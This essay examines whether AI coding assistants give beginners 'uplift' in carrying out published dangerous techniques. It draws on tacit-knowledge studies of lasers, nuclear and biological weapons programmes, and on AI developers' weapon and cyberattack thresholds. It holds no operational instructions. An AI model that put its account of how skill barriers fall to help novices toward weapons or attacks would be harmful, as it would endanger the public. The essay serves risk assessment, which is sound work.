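# Measuring whether AI coding assistants help beginners carry out long-published techniques

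## The question and the terms it needs

AI coding assistants are programs that write and correct code when a person asks in ordinary language. People with no training in programming now use them for work that used to require a programmer. AI companies and outside researchers have tried to measure how much these assistants, and chatbots in general, help people with harmful tasks such as breaking into a computer network or making a biological weapon. They call the difference the AI makes "uplift".

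The measurements bear on an older question of why so few people have used the dangerous methods that are already published. Textbooks, journal articles and security bulletins describe a great many of them, and some of those descriptions are decades old and publicly available. Much of the reason is that most people don't want to use them. But governments with plenty of will and money have also struggled to carry out published methods, so secrecy can't be the only obstacle. What AI changes depends on what the other obstacle is. An AI that only applies old knowledge can change a lot if people failed mainly because they couldn't get a published method to work. But if the published methods were never good enough to do much harm, the danger lies in AI coming up with better ones.

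### What a page can carry

A published technique is a method that publicly available sources described before the study or event in question. A method first posted online the day after a break-in was therefore not a published technique at the time of the break-in. Tide prediction is a harmless example of a published technique. Nineteenth-century scientists learned to forecast the height of the sea at a harbour by adding together regular waves, each with its own period, size and timing, and textbooks have explained the method ever since.

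The tide formula and the table of numbers for each harbour are explicit knowledge, which words, diagrams, formulas or code can store and pass on. In *Learning to build the bomb*, an article on where states find their nuclear experts, Carrigan (2007) follows Graham Spinardi and Donald MacKenzie in distinguishing this from tacit knowledge, which they define as knowledge that "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly". People get tacit knowledge by practice or from someone who already has it, preferably in person. Carrigan writes that most of the explicit knowledge about nuclear weapons is available, but states that want the weapons still have to train or recruit people. Tide prediction also draws on tacit knowledge. Someone experienced in predicting tides who looks at a forecast that is an hour out all summer sees at once that the program has ignored daylight saving time,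 which the textbook chapter may well not mention.

The "perhaps" in that definition covers both know-how that nobody has written down yet, such as the daylight-saving tip, and know-how that can't be put into words in a way that spares the learner practice, such as balancing on a bicycle. The sociologist Harry Collins built a classification on differences of this kind. A chatbot works in words, so it can pass on know-how that nobody had collected in one place, but it is much less able to pass on physical skills. Software is different because practice consists largely of running code and reading the output, which some AI systems can do themselves.

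### Novices, uplift and two sorts of tool

A novice is a person without training in the field of the task, so an experienced programmer is a novice in a biology laboratory. A result about "novices" means little unless the reader knows who could take part in the study.

Uplift is the difference AI access makes to what people achieve, compared with the same people or similar people without it. The comparison is usually with a control group, whose members work without AI but can use ordinary internet search. Suppose 12 of 40 beginners with an assistant produce a correct tide table, and 4 of 40 in the control group do. The uplift is 20 percentage points, which can also be reported as a threefold increase and then sounds larger. Readers cannot tell from either figure how the assistant helped. Both figures also depend on what counts as success. A participant who understands the formula but never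 gets the program to run has made progress but has not achieved end-to-end completion, which means finishing every step.

A coding assistant writes and corrects code when a person asks. For example, the person runs the tide program, pastes the error message into the chat, gets a corrected line back and runs the program again. A coding agent also runs the code, reads the results and continues with little human direction. If asked for a tide table, it can look up the harbour's numbers, write the program, compare the output with the official table and fix any mismatch.

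### Four kinds of help

Retrieval help is help in finding and understanding a published technique. A beginner who wants to predict tide times may not know that a standard method exists or what to search for. An assistant can name the method and explain it. If AI helps mostly in this way, uplift should shrink once everyone, including the control group, has the published source and a clear explanation of it. Uplift should also be largest where the source is obscure or badly written.

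Execution help is help in making the technique work, such as writing code, fixing errors or choosing the next step. With this kind of help, by contrast, uplift should remain large when everyone already has the source. In an invented example, 10% of beginners without a textbook finish alone and 50% finish with AI. Both groups then get the textbook, and the AI group stays at 50%. If the control group rises to 45%, the assistant had mostly been helping beginners find information that the textbook contains. If the control group rises only to 15%, most of the help lies in execution.

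Long tasks should show execution help most clearly. If a task has ten steps and a beginner has an 80% chance of getting past each one, independently of the others, about 11% of beginners finish. If the chance at each step rises to 95%, about 60% finish. A modest improvement at each step, with no new ideas, can therefore turn a method that few beginners complete into one that most do.

Retrieval help and execution help can overlap. Explaining a paragraph that the beginner has misread helps them understand it, but if the explanation comes when the program crashes, the beginner also learns from it what to do next.

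AI may also encourage people to start and persist. Someone who expects the assistant to help them finish will begin a project they would otherwise have dismissed, and will try a fifth time after four failures. If so, the AI group should make more attempts and put in more hours, with about the same success per attempt. A trial that pays everyone to stay to the end would hide most of this effect, though it could matter a good deal outside the trial, where nobody pays people to persist. Encouragement can also leave people sure of a tide table that is wrong.

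New knowledge means a method or finding that was not in the open literature before the AI produced it, such as an unpublished way of forecasting tides that works better than the textbook method. Supplying a published method that the user didn't know is retrieval. If uplift comes from new knowledge, AI users should succeed where the published techniques fail even for experts who have the source in front of them. Experts should also gain at least as much as beginners, since they are better able to recognise and use a good new method.

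In software, AI can already produce new knowledge. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, which the company released in September 2026, reports that with the right tools and access the model can find previously unknown security flaws and develop new ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. But a beginner's gains could still come from other kinds of help, because the same model can also write routine code and explain an old manual.

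In another case, an agent does the work and the person learns nothing. The person doesn't need to understand the method, whether it is old or new. Beginners should then finish about as often as experts using the same agent, and should be back where they started when they lose access to it. By contrast, help with execution in conversation should teach the person something, because they have at least seen the errors. When the agent is fully independent, "uplift to novices" is a slightly odd name for the result, because the study measures what the agent can do, plus the novice's ability to ask.

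None of these explanations excludes the others, and a single project could draw on all of them.

### Skill and ability

The agent case is close to what the security writer Bruce Schneier describes in *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (July 2026). He argues that for most of history skill and ability were the same, because a person had to know how to do something in order to do it. Computers separated the two, he says, and AI is widening the gap. In 1998, members of the hacker group L0pht told a US Senate committee that they could take down the internet in 30 minutes. Schneier regards this claim as part truth and part bravado, but what they did took skill. "Script kiddies", as hackers mockingly called them, needed very little skill because they ran tools that others had written. Schneier thinks AI extends this pattern, although he grants that AI systems still do better when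 skilled attackers use them.

Schneier also points out that doctors know how to poison people and bridge engineers know where a bridge is weak, yet murderous doctors and terrorist engineers are rare. He argues that the long process of acquiring the skill also instils a moral code. The library may therefore have gone unused partly because the years of study kept out dangerous people as well as incompetent ones. An AI that makes the study unnecessary removes that filter, even if it adds no facts to the library. A reader commenting as Winter suggested a more mundane mechanism, that teachers tend to fail students they consider dangerous and few people with violent impulses can hide them for a decade.

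The essay argues from history and analogy, without measuring how much beginners gain, and it is inconsistent about what is scarce. Schneier treats advice as scarce when he warns of a world in which every random person has "good poisoning advice", but treats competence as scarce when he writes of ability without skill. Another commenter, Clive Robinson, objected to the claim about advice, saying that most people can already get it from libraries and research databases but lack the ability to use it. His objection is fair, but it rather strengthens the argument about skill, because if competence was the barrier, a machine that supplies competence matters more than one that supplies facts.

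### Known and novel threats in the developers' rules

The largest AI developers have built a version of this distinction into their safety rules. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, each publish a framework of capability thresholds and plan stronger protections for any model that crosses one. Both companies treat help with known weapons separately from help with novel ones.

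Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December. Its threshold for "non-novel" chemical and biological weapons covers AI systems that can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use weapons that could do catastrophic damage. The "novel" threshold covers systems that can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" now needed to develop new weapons. Footnotes describe the user as a well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes. They add that the experts whom the AI replaces might number in the hundreds worldwide, and that the comparison is with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023.

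So "novel" describes the weapon, and the help can be of any kind. A team might develop such a weapon because the AI supplied a new idea, or because it did a specialist's ordinary work well enough that the team no longer needed the specialist. Anthropic revised this threshold in May 2026. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary from August, Zvi Mowshowitz objected that the new version covers only substitution for scarce expertise and leaves out other routes.

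Judging whether a model has crossed such a line is hard in either case. Anthropic put stronger protections around Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, saying it could no longer confidently rule out uplift to people with basic science backgrounds. It concluded that the later Claude Mythos 5.1 did not reach the novel threshold, but an outside review by MCNAIR pointed out that much of the evidence came from exercises that may have involved fewer than ten experts.

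OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels, High and Critical. For biology and chemistry, a model is High if it gives "novices" meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. It is Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or if, connected to equipment, it can carry out the whole production cycle without human intervention. The second route to Critical includes threats that are already regulated, so an old threat can reach that level when the model, acting as an agent, does all the work. OpenAI also tests whether a risk is "net new". An outcome qualifies if it was not possible with existing tools at that scale, at that cost or for that kind of person, so an old method can qualify if a model lets new kinds of people use it.

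OpenAI defines a novice as "anyone with a basic relevant technical background", so a trial of complete beginners does not quite test its High threshold. It is also unclear how many novices must succeed for the threshold to be met. AI Lab Watch complained in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the wording could mean 0.01% of novices or all of them.

OpenAI is also rewriting the framework, as it announced on 18 August 2026. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that most of the framework dates from December 2023 and no longer fits the systems the company is building. In September OpenAI still applied the 2025 wording to Astra, its first model to reach the Critical level for cyberattacks.

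Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's framework sets a threshold for what a beginner can do with a published attack technique and a coding assistant. Anthropic's table of thresholds has no row for cyberattacks, an omission that Mowshowitz called odd. OpenAI's has one, but it does not mention novices. A model is High if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating whole operations or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws. It is Critical if it can produce working exploits for unknown flaws across many well-defended systems without human intervention, or devise and carry out new attack strategies from a general goal. AI Lab Watch saw a related gap in the High level's emphasis on automation, since AI might massively boost human attackers well before it automates their work.

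## Laser builders who could not work from the papers alone

In the summer of 1971 the sociologist Harry Collins set out to find every laboratory in Britain that was building the transversely excited atmospheric (TEA) laser, a new kind of carbon dioxide laser. Gas lasers can give more power at higher pressure, but the electric discharge that drives them then tends to collapse into an arc. A Canadian defence laboratory prevented this by firing very short pulses across the gas instead of along it. It had a working laser in 1968 but kept it secret until announcing it in early 1970. The equipment was not expensive, at between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days.

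In *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) describes finding seven laboratories by asking at each one who else was building the laser. To check for others, he sent a questionnaire to every physics department in the country, which turned up three laboratories, looked through applications to the Science Research Council, which turned up four, and searched for articles that cited the original papers, which turned up one. He already had all of them. Seven is a small number, but it probably included nearly every laboratory in Britain that was trying to build the laser at the time.

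He could also easily tell who had succeeded, because the laser either worked or didn't. In a *Physics Today* Q&A (2021), he recalled that the beam was strong enough to make the laboratory wall smoke.

Nobody Collins spoke to had built a TEA laser from written sources alone, even counting preprints and internal reports, and several had tried. The laboratories that learned to build one did so by visiting or phoning a laboratory that already had one, or by exchanging staff with it. Even that often failed at first. One British group, which started too late to be in his sample, built what looked to them like an exact copy of a working laser, but gave up when it didn't work.

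### Long leads and banister rails

Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, give the fullest account of what could go wrong. The laser needed a capacitor about the size of a car battery, with a lead running to the top electrode. A circuit diagram shows that the two are connected but not where to put them, so people working from the diagram stood the heavy capacitor on the bench, which made the lead too long. A long lead has high inductance, meaning that it resists sudden changes in current, and this laser depended on sudden pulses. People who had visited a working laboratory copied its layout, mounting the capacitor upside down in a metal frame just above the electrode, and didn't need to know why it worked. The inductance explanation became common knowledge only later and had reached hobbyists by 2020. Hackaday's *No Doorknobs Needed for This Nitrogen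 Laser Build* (2020) describes Les Wright, who builds a related type of TEA laser at home and looks for capacitors with very low inductance.

In the other well-known case, the laboratory that supplied the design for one version of the laser passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. One British laboratory found the machining impossible. The precision was unnecessary. Another British laboratory had filed the shapes roughly from templates and an American one had used lengths of aluminium banister rail, both with complete success. Collins estimated that the lack of contact between laboratories had wasted perhaps six months and £2,000.

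In both stories, one sentence from the right person would have been enough ("keep that lead short", "a rough shape will do"), and somebody could have written that sentence down.

Secrecy was also part of the reason builders could not work from the papers alone. The British laboratories competed with one another, and one scientist told Collins that he always told the truth "but not the whole truth". A member of the Canadian laboratory said that a published article is "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". In Collins's judgement, the early articles were published to claim priority and for little else. Half a century later he told Physics Today that the journals had contained "very good information", which is hard to reconcile with his earlier view. If the articles left out details on purpose, the failures are better evidence about those articles than about the limits of writing in general.

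Collins acknowledged other limits. The field was so new that the builders had learned little of the relevant know-how in their training, and he called it "probably untypically suitable" for illustrating his thesis. He also granted that a laboratory could reinvent the laser without reading anything. A British and a French laboratory had been no more than six months behind the Canadians with the more advanced version. By the time he wrote, one unusually detailed article had appeared, with scale drawings, part numbers and instructions for making a special cutting tool. An American university laboratory was trying to build a laser from it, but had first phoned its authors to ask whether the tolerances were right.

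He established that a handful of competent laboratories could not build the laser from print alone in the first few years. A technique published decades ago has had much longer to collect manuals, corrections and worked examples, so print should be more useful to its readers.

### A crystal that would not ring for long enough

His later study of sapphire concerns a result that nobody in the West could match for almost twenty years. A crystal set vibrating rings like a bell, and its quality factor, or Q, measures how slowly the ringing dies away. A group at Moscow State University had for years reported Qs of up to 400 million for sapphire at room temperature. Physicists elsewhere wanted a material with such a high Q for the mirrors of gravitational-wave detectors, but until the summer of 1999 nobody outside Moscow had measured more than about 50 million.

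*Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2000) follows a group at Glasgow University that finally measured a high Q in sapphire, meaning that the crystal's vibrations die away slowly. The experimenter hangs the crystal in a loop of thread inside a vacuum chamber, sets it vibrating and times the decay with a laser. Any friction drains energy and lowers the reading. Members of the group spent a week in Moscow in 1998, and a Russian scientist whom Collins calls Chekhov then spent a week in Glasgow, but they got no high reading in either place. The group then tried twenty ways of hanging a crystal Chekhov had left behind, and got no higher than about 20 million. When they wrote to him, he checked his notebooks and told them the crystal wasn't as good as he had said. They kept trying because they had watched him work and trusted him. In June 1999, after another visit and another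 week of work, they measured more than 100 million. One of them later repeated the result at Stanford with no Russian present.

Contact was not strictly necessary here either, since an Australian group briefly reported in July 1999 that it had replicated the Russian result independently. We also can't tell from one case how much of Glasgow's success came from technique and how much from the confidence to keep trying. Collins thought confidence mattered enough that he suggested scientists report how many attempts a result had taken, so that readers would know how long to persevere.

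Mistakes are harder to notice in the sapphire measurement than in the laser, because a badly hung crystal still gives a believable low Q, while a badly built laser produces no beam. This difference matters for software. The Glasgow leader admitted that his group used to accept a Q after getting the same figure several times in a morning. Chekhov would keep making tiny changes for days.

### Five kinds of know-how, and what code does to them

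Collins lists five kinds of tacit knowledge, with laboratories in mind. In software, many errors show up as soon as the program runs, and trying again takes very little effort.

Concealed knowledge is what people keep to themselves or what a journal has no room for. Chekhov, for instance, did most of his test runs at a poorer vacuum, which halved the waiting time. Computing papers also leave out details. *The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026) reports that papers gave sufficient detail for only 37.3% of coding requirements, and that missing hyperparameters, the settings chosen before training a model, made up 26.2% of all the gaps. A coding assistant can often guess such a setting from similar programs or try several values, and one of them may work just as well as the original even if the original is secret.

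Mismatched salience means that an expert and a learner focus on different things, so the expert doesn't mention what matters and the learner doesn't ask. Nobody working from the laser diagram would have thought to ask where to put the capacitor. A chat assistant only partly solves this problem, because the beginner decides what to paste into the chat and may leave out the line that matters. A coding agent can read the whole folder and the error log.

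Ostensive knowledge is knowledge that has to be shown. The Moscow group's book recommended a fatty film, such as pork fat, between thread and crystal, but words could not convey how much to use. Chekhov sometimes greased the thread by running it across the bridge of his nose. The Glasgow group ran it behind the ear instead, found that some people's skin worked better than others', and recorded whose grease they had used. Very little in pure software has to be shown this way, because code, settings and error messages are text that anyone can copy exactly.

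Unrecognised knowledge consists of habits that matter although neither teacher nor learner realises it. Anyone who copied the upside-down capacitor without thinking about inductance had this kind of knowledge. Here an assistant may do better than a human teacher, because it has learned from an enormous number of programs, including habits that no programmer ever explained. In *What Papers Don't Tell You*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) built agents to exploit this. The agents compare a paper with the code of related papers, run and debug their own version, and look for practices that many similar programs share. On 40 papers, the agents' programs came within about 10% of the official ones' performance on average. That is impressive, but Li and colleagues count as tacit only those decisions that an agent can recover with enough related code and feedback, which excludes any know-how that stays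 out of reach.

The remaining kind is what Collins called uncognizable knowledge, the things people do without knowing how. His example was speaking one's native language in acceptable phrases. Language models now do this routinely, although in 2000 it must have looked like the last thing a machine would learn. In *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, Collins (2024) accepts that these models undergo something "much closer to human socialisation" than older, rule-based AI did.

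He still makes the argument, though. Collins and Thorne maintain that new know-how starts in conversation among small groups of specialists and reaches language models only when someone writes it down. In April 2025 they gave 20 models a well-known puzzle about a game show with a car and two goats as prizes, but set it after an apocalypse. Every model gave the textbook advice for winning the car, while all ten people whose answers they counted raised the possibility that a survivor would rather have a goat. Collins and Thorne expected the models to catch up within a year or two, once people had discussed the new version in print. Their objection is strongest for methods as new as the TEA laser was in 1971. It is much weaker for a long-published technique, because its practitioners have had decades to write down what they once only told each other. A coding agent can also run the program to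 find out things nobody has written down.

A larger worry is that errors in software aren't always easy to notice. A crash is obvious, like the dead laser, but a tide table that is an hour off all summer can look right, as the sapphire reading could. Being able to try again easily doesn't help a beginner who doesn't know the answer is wrong.

### Buying the laser

According to Collins, difficult procedures become routine in four ways. First, people in contact with each other notice things that weren't obvious before. Second, better science turns unrecognised knowledge into explicit knowledge, as happened with inductance. Third, skills that remain tacit spread until most people in the field have them. Fourth, someone packages the procedure in "turnkey" form, so users no longer need the know-how. Collins reports that one British laboratory took this last route early on, buying a TEA laser after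 it failed to build one. Ready-made hacking tools also remove the need for know-how, since people can use them without being able to write their own.

AI developers now also package know-how for agents in folders called skills. A skill contains written instructions, often with scripts, and the agent opens it when it seems useful. *SkillsBench* (2026) found that skills prepared by people raised agents' success rates by 18.2 to 24.8 percentage points. Skills that the agents wrote for themselves before starting work lowered success rates by 8.1 to 11.5 points, compared with having no skill. Tao, Wu and colleagues (2026) let an agent revise its skills after studying how earlier attempts had failed, in a study called *Skill∞*. The agent's success rate on 83 tasks reached 60.7%, compared with 56.4% using skills written by people.

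Laser builders twice told Collins about failed attempts to learn from a person who "had all the particulars" but had never built the laser. A chatbot that has only read about a technique is in much the same position, unlike an agent that has tried it, failed and corrected its notes. The skills experiments tested agents working alone, so they don't measure uplift to beginners, but a beginner who starts an agent with a well-tested skill has more or less obtained a working technique without having to learn it.

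### Drawing the know-how out of experts

AI can also help put know-how into words. Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) tested this with mathematics tutoring in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*. Earlier researchers had interviewed four expert tutors and condensed their method into three steps. Cho and colleagues instead asked GPT-4o to work out how the experts think from 320 short tutoring conversations. Each conversation included a child's mistake, a novice's reply and an expert's reply.

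They then recruited people with no experience of tutoring mathematics and randomly assigned them to five groups, with 85 to 99 people in each after exclusions. Everyone replied to five pupils' mistakes. GPT-4o scored the replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness and caring, and the researchers compared them with experts' replies to the same mistakes. Novices without guidance scored 0.84 points below the experts. Those given the experts' own three steps scored 0.43 points below, and those given the guidance that the model had drawn from the conversations scored about the same as the experts. The 0.52-point difference between those two kinds of guidance was statistically significant. Guidance that the model wrote without seeing any conversations worked no better than the experts' three steps, so the improvement over those steps came from the examples of real practice.

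However, most of the gain was in how caring the replies were. The improvement in usefulness over the experts' steps was not significant. One of the model's eight steps was to begin by acknowledging the pupil's effort, which is sound advice but hardly specialist knowledge, and about 60% of the replies in that group opened with a phrase like "Good try". In a separate test where the model wrote the replies, general tips from two public web pages scored about as well overall as the extracted guidance, although the extracted guidance did make the replies more useful. GPT-4o also graded work that followed its own advice. Cho and colleagues checked whether this affected the results, and found a similar pattern with another company's model and fairly good agreement with eight experienced tutors. When they repeated the test of model-written replies with a much weaker model, the guidance didn't help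 at all.

Laboratory work, unlike programming or tutoring by text, doesn't leave a complete record of what the expert did. A start-up named Transfyr is trying to create one with cameras, microphones and sensors. The New York Times (2026) reported in August on a technician, Charlie Low, whose colleagues admired her for getting experiments to work. The recordings showed that, without realising it, she was letting one reaction run for 120 seconds instead of the prescribed 90 because she started her timer late. The extra time improved the result. This is a near-perfect case of unrecognised knowledge, but only one anecdote. Brian Nosek, who studies replication, suggested a proper test: record half of a group of 50 laboratories and see whether that half makes more progress. Collins told the newspaper he was optimistic about molecular biology, because the field is mature and has worked out many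 of its fundamentals. He expected much less in fields where scientists still disagree about which experiments matter.

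## What weapons programmes show about written knowledge

Harry Collins's laser builders had small budgets and depended on what their rivals chose to publish. Governments that want nuclear weapons have spent enormous sums, and a few have had the plans. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued that these governments couldn't work from paper alone either. They concluded that if everyone stopped designing nuclear weapons for long enough, people would partly forget how to make them.

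### How the world could forget the bomb

The argument, which MacKenzie reprinted the following year in *Knowing Machines* (1996), begins with how knowledge gets lost. Explicit knowledge is almost impossible to lose once enough libraries hold it, but tacit knowledge disappears if the people who have it stop practising and train no successors. Anyone who wants it back has no complete instructions to follow and has to work it out again, which may be as hard as the first time.

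The next premise is that designing nuclear weapons depends on this kind of knowledge. The physicists of the Manhattan Project, the American wartime effort to build the bomb, didn't expect that. Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, warned Edward Teller not to join the laboratory at Los Alamos, because he thought the rest would be easy once somebody had produced the nuclear material. In 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, who went on to direct the laboratory, thought the theoretical problems might need three experienced people and about as many younger ones. Less than three years later Los Alamos had a technical staff of about 3,000. Some of the growth came from extra work the laboratory took on, but much came from practical matters that had looked simple in advance.

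MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed nearly fifty current and former staff of the weapons laboratories, who said that the work still required judgement after half a century of experience. They said a new designer needs five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. Estimates of how many good designers the United States had in the late 1980s ranged from about fifty to about seventy. Designers had huge computer programs for simulating explosions, but they considered a prediction pretty good if the test result came within 25% of it. They learned which of a program's approximations to trust by working with older designers, who also reviewed their proposals. One designer tried to write all of this down in a secret textbook but gave up.

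The last premise is that countries which got the bomb later had to reinvent it as well as copy it. The Soviet Union is close to a pure test of written knowledge, because nobody from the American project joined the Soviet one. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos who spied for Moscow, gave the Soviets a detailed description and diagram of an American bomb, which is far more than any published source contained. The Soviet team still took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had taken, and its leader, Yuli Khariton, recalled that his people had to repeat all the calculations and experiments. He ended up needing several times the 70 people he had first requested for the design centre, a number that had been questioned as too high.

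More than twenty British scientists had worked at Los Alamos, and some of them helped to write a manual from memory so that Britain could skip the laborious part, but Britain had to do that work anyway. Planners in 1944 had pictured a research establishment with fewer than 400 staff, but by early 1952 the programme employed more than 5,000, not counting industrial workers. The British also changed the design twice, so they weren't making an exact copy. Pakistan reportedly received a proven design from China and then needed several years to master it.

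If all this is right, the designers' judgement would be lost after a pause in design of about two generations, even though the documents survived. Anyone who wanted the weapons back would have to go through something like the original invention, as MacKenzie and Spinardi wrote in The Independent in 1995. They thought a nuclear test ban could accidentally cause some of this loss. The United States set a small precedent when it stopped testing for three years from 1958. Some senior people left, and those who remained increasingly trusted their computer programs. When testing resumed, one explosion showed that the programs had badly underestimated how ageing affected the weapons.

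Ritchie (2023) later widened this idea in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, which treats disarmament as the "unmaking" of a whole system of materials, institutions and skills. The loss of tacit knowledge is one part of that unmaking.

### Delay or barrier

MacKenzie and Spinardi are unusually open about the weaknesses in their case. Many of the designers they interviewed opposed a test ban, and so had a strong reason to stress a kind of judgement that only testing could maintain. The two sociologists reply that the minority of staff who favoured a ban described the work in the same way, as did the computer specialists, who might have been expected to boast about their programs. That reply is reasonable, but a second objection is harder to answer. Nearly all of the interviewees had worked on very refined weapons, where small errors matter most, and a cruder weapon would presumably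 demand less judgement.

The length of each programme is also poor evidence because, as MacKenzie and Spinardi point out, nearly every country had to produce its own nuclear material. That is a vast industrial job, so nobody can tell how long the design alone would have taken. In the two best-documented cases, the country with more first-hand experience took longer. Britain had both the manual and the veterans and took five years, while the Soviet Union had only documents and took four. This is probably because Stalin gave his programme enormous priority and Britain had less to spend. But if money and urgency can outweigh twenty people's first-hand experience, then such experience is not the only thing that affects how long a programme takes.

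Up to 1995, as far as outsiders could tell, every nuclear programme outside the United States had succeeded in its first test. MacKenzie and Spinardi grant that this counts against a strong version of their view. North Korea's first test, in 2006, later broke the run with a very small explosion. In the United States, the second weapons laboratory, Livermore, opened in 1952 with access to everything Los Alamos had written down, but its first two tests fizzled, and the first left its own tower standing. Livermore was deliberately trying new designs, so its failures are weak evidence about whether written instructions are enough to copy an existing one.

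Iraq is a better case because it could buy much of what earlier countries had to make. Its programme ran from about the mid-1970s to the Gulf War of 1991, with plenty of money, a large trained workforce, a thorough search of the literature and a long list of foreign equipment. By the end it had at least five designs, each better than the one before, but no final one. Inspectors and analysts attributed much of this to a shortage of skilled people, though Israel had also bombed the Iraqi reactor in 1981 and some of the equipment never arrived.

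In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, published in the CIA's journal in 2013, the historian Michael Aaron Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge makes a programme fail more often at the start, cost more and take longer, but probably doesn't stop it. This seems the most defensible reading, and an Iranian case that Carrigan describes fits it well. Iran had all the information and materials it needed to build centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, but many of them destroyed themselves. The engineers eventually traced the trouble to a small habit of the technicians who assembled the machines. No document had warned them about it, and they found it by trial and error, losing some machines and probably a few weeks.

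Carrigan also observed that successful programmes almost always relied on their own citizens, many of whom had trained in foreign civilian laboratories and come home. Five South African laboratory heads, for example, had trained at one American centre. After 1991 Western governments feared that unemployed Soviet weapons scientists would sell their services abroad, but no exodus to would-be nuclear states followed. Know-how did spread between countries, but through ordinary scientific education, well before anyone began designing a weapon.

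### Three physicists and a library

In the spring of 1964 Livermore began an experiment to find out whether a state without nuclear weapons could design one from open sources. American officials were worried about the "Nth country", meaning whichever state would get the bomb next. The laboratory gave the job to two physicists who had just finished their doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn. Robert Selden joined them in March 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. None of them had worked on weapons, so they were novices in that field, though not in physics.

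The National Security Archive (2025), a research group in Washington that obtains and publishes declassified documents, has assembled the surviving records. The physicists could use unclassified literature and the laboratory's computers, but no secret material. They could communicate only in writing with the committee overseeing them. James Frank, the weapons designer who edited the final report, explained that the writing rule was meant to prevent leaks through "raised eyebrows or surprised expressions". He evidently believed that beginners could learn things from an expert's reactions that they couldn't find in the published literature.

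Livermore expected the work to take a year. It lasted until 1967, much of it part-time, and took about three person-years. The physicists produced a design on paper, apparently detailed enough for a machine shop to work from. They had picked the harder of the two basic types of bomb, partly because it was more interesting. Two Livermore colleagues who reviewed the work remarked that a real government might care less about scientific appeal and more about quick results.

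The physicists never had to obtain nuclear material or make any parts. Their report assumed the factories, with an estimated $60 million for the plants to produce the material and several hundred people to run them. They didn't have to hide anything from inspectors or keep a large staff working together for years. They also had help that a real Nth country would have lacked. According to Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026), when the physicists wanted to run a test, they described it in writing, and anonymous bomb designers calculated the result and sent it back. This may be the most important detail in the experiment, because even if these experienced people supplied nothing else, they gave the physicists feedback that a beginner with a textbook usually lacks.

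Whether the bomb would have worked is still partly secret. Dobson remembered Frank telling him and Selden, after their last briefing, that it would have made an impressive bang, of the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima. Wellerstein (2012), a historian of nuclear secrecy, was unconvinced. He pointed out in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)* that the government had blacked out nearly everything that bears on the question. In what remains of their critique, the reviewers say that the laboratory's own calculations disagreed with the physicists' numbers and that the physicists were overconfident. Wellerstein found no sign in the report that anyone except the three physicists expected the design to perform as planned, and his hunch was that it would have yielded a few kilotons at most.

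The records released since then weaken his case somewhat. In his introduction to the official briefings, Frank described the experiment as a success, and the State Department called the design workable in a notice. Neither description includes supporting figures or indicates how close the bomb would have come to its intended power. Still, it now looks more likely than it did in 2012 that three able outsiders designed a bomb that would have exploded.

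So people on both sides cite the experiment. Nautilus took it to show that nuclear material, not scientific know-how, was the limiting factor. The National Security Archive highlights Frank's own view that stolen blueprints would convey some basic facts but that real understanding was much harder to transfer. Frank also doubted that just any three physicists could have done it, since these three ranked in the top quarter of American physics PhDs.

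The two readings conflict less than they seem to. MacKenzie and Spinardi did not deny that outsiders could sketch a roughly feasible bomb, and they mention undergraduates at Princeton and MIT who reportedly did so. They claimed that turning a sketch into a weapon people can rely on takes judgement and a large organisation. The experiment did not involve such an organisation, and the government has not released the evidence about reliability. The experiment does count against the strong tacit-knowledge view on the narrower question of whether good physicists could get from the open literature to a serious design without a teacher. The physicists took three years, and professionals answered their questions about test results.

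### Biological programmes and how their managers ran them

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a scholar at George Mason University, has done the most to extend this kind of history to biological weapons. Her 2014 book *Barriers to Bioweapons* draws on archives and long interviews with scientists from the former American and Soviet programmes. She found that developing such weapons was slow and expensive, and rarely produced the expected results however much a government invested.

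Besides the two superpowers, she studied Iraq, South Africa and Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995. The Soviet programme employed tens of thousands of people, while Aum had a small group of members with scientific training and a good deal of money. *Book review: Barriers to Bioweapons* judges that none of the five got much for its efforts, and accepts her account of why.

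Ben Ouagrham-Gormley gives management as much weight as skill. In an earlier article (2012), she argued that a programme can gather all the relevant information, and even the relevant experts, and still fail. Success also depended on how managers organised the work, how the parts of the programme fitted together and the social setting. These factors held back South Africa and Aum as well as the larger programmes. A scholars' roundtable published by ISSF, a forum for research on international security, noted how much she had borrowed from business-school case studies and the study of organisations.

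In her account, management and know-how are hard to separate because management controls how know-how spreads. A director who divides scientists into separate groups for secrecy, or who punishes bad news, stops them learning from one another, even if every group has excellent people and a full library. When scientists seem from outside to lack know-how, someone two buildings away may already have it. A reviewer for the Arms Control Association stressed that several things shape a programme's fate, including politics and regulation.

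Aum offers a rough comparison within a single group. With much the same leaders and money, it made a chemical weapon that killed people, while its biological attacks are not known to have killed anyone. Bad management alone can't explain that difference, so something about the biological task must have been harder for the group. It may have lacked tacit skill or simply made a mistake, and we can't tell which from one case.

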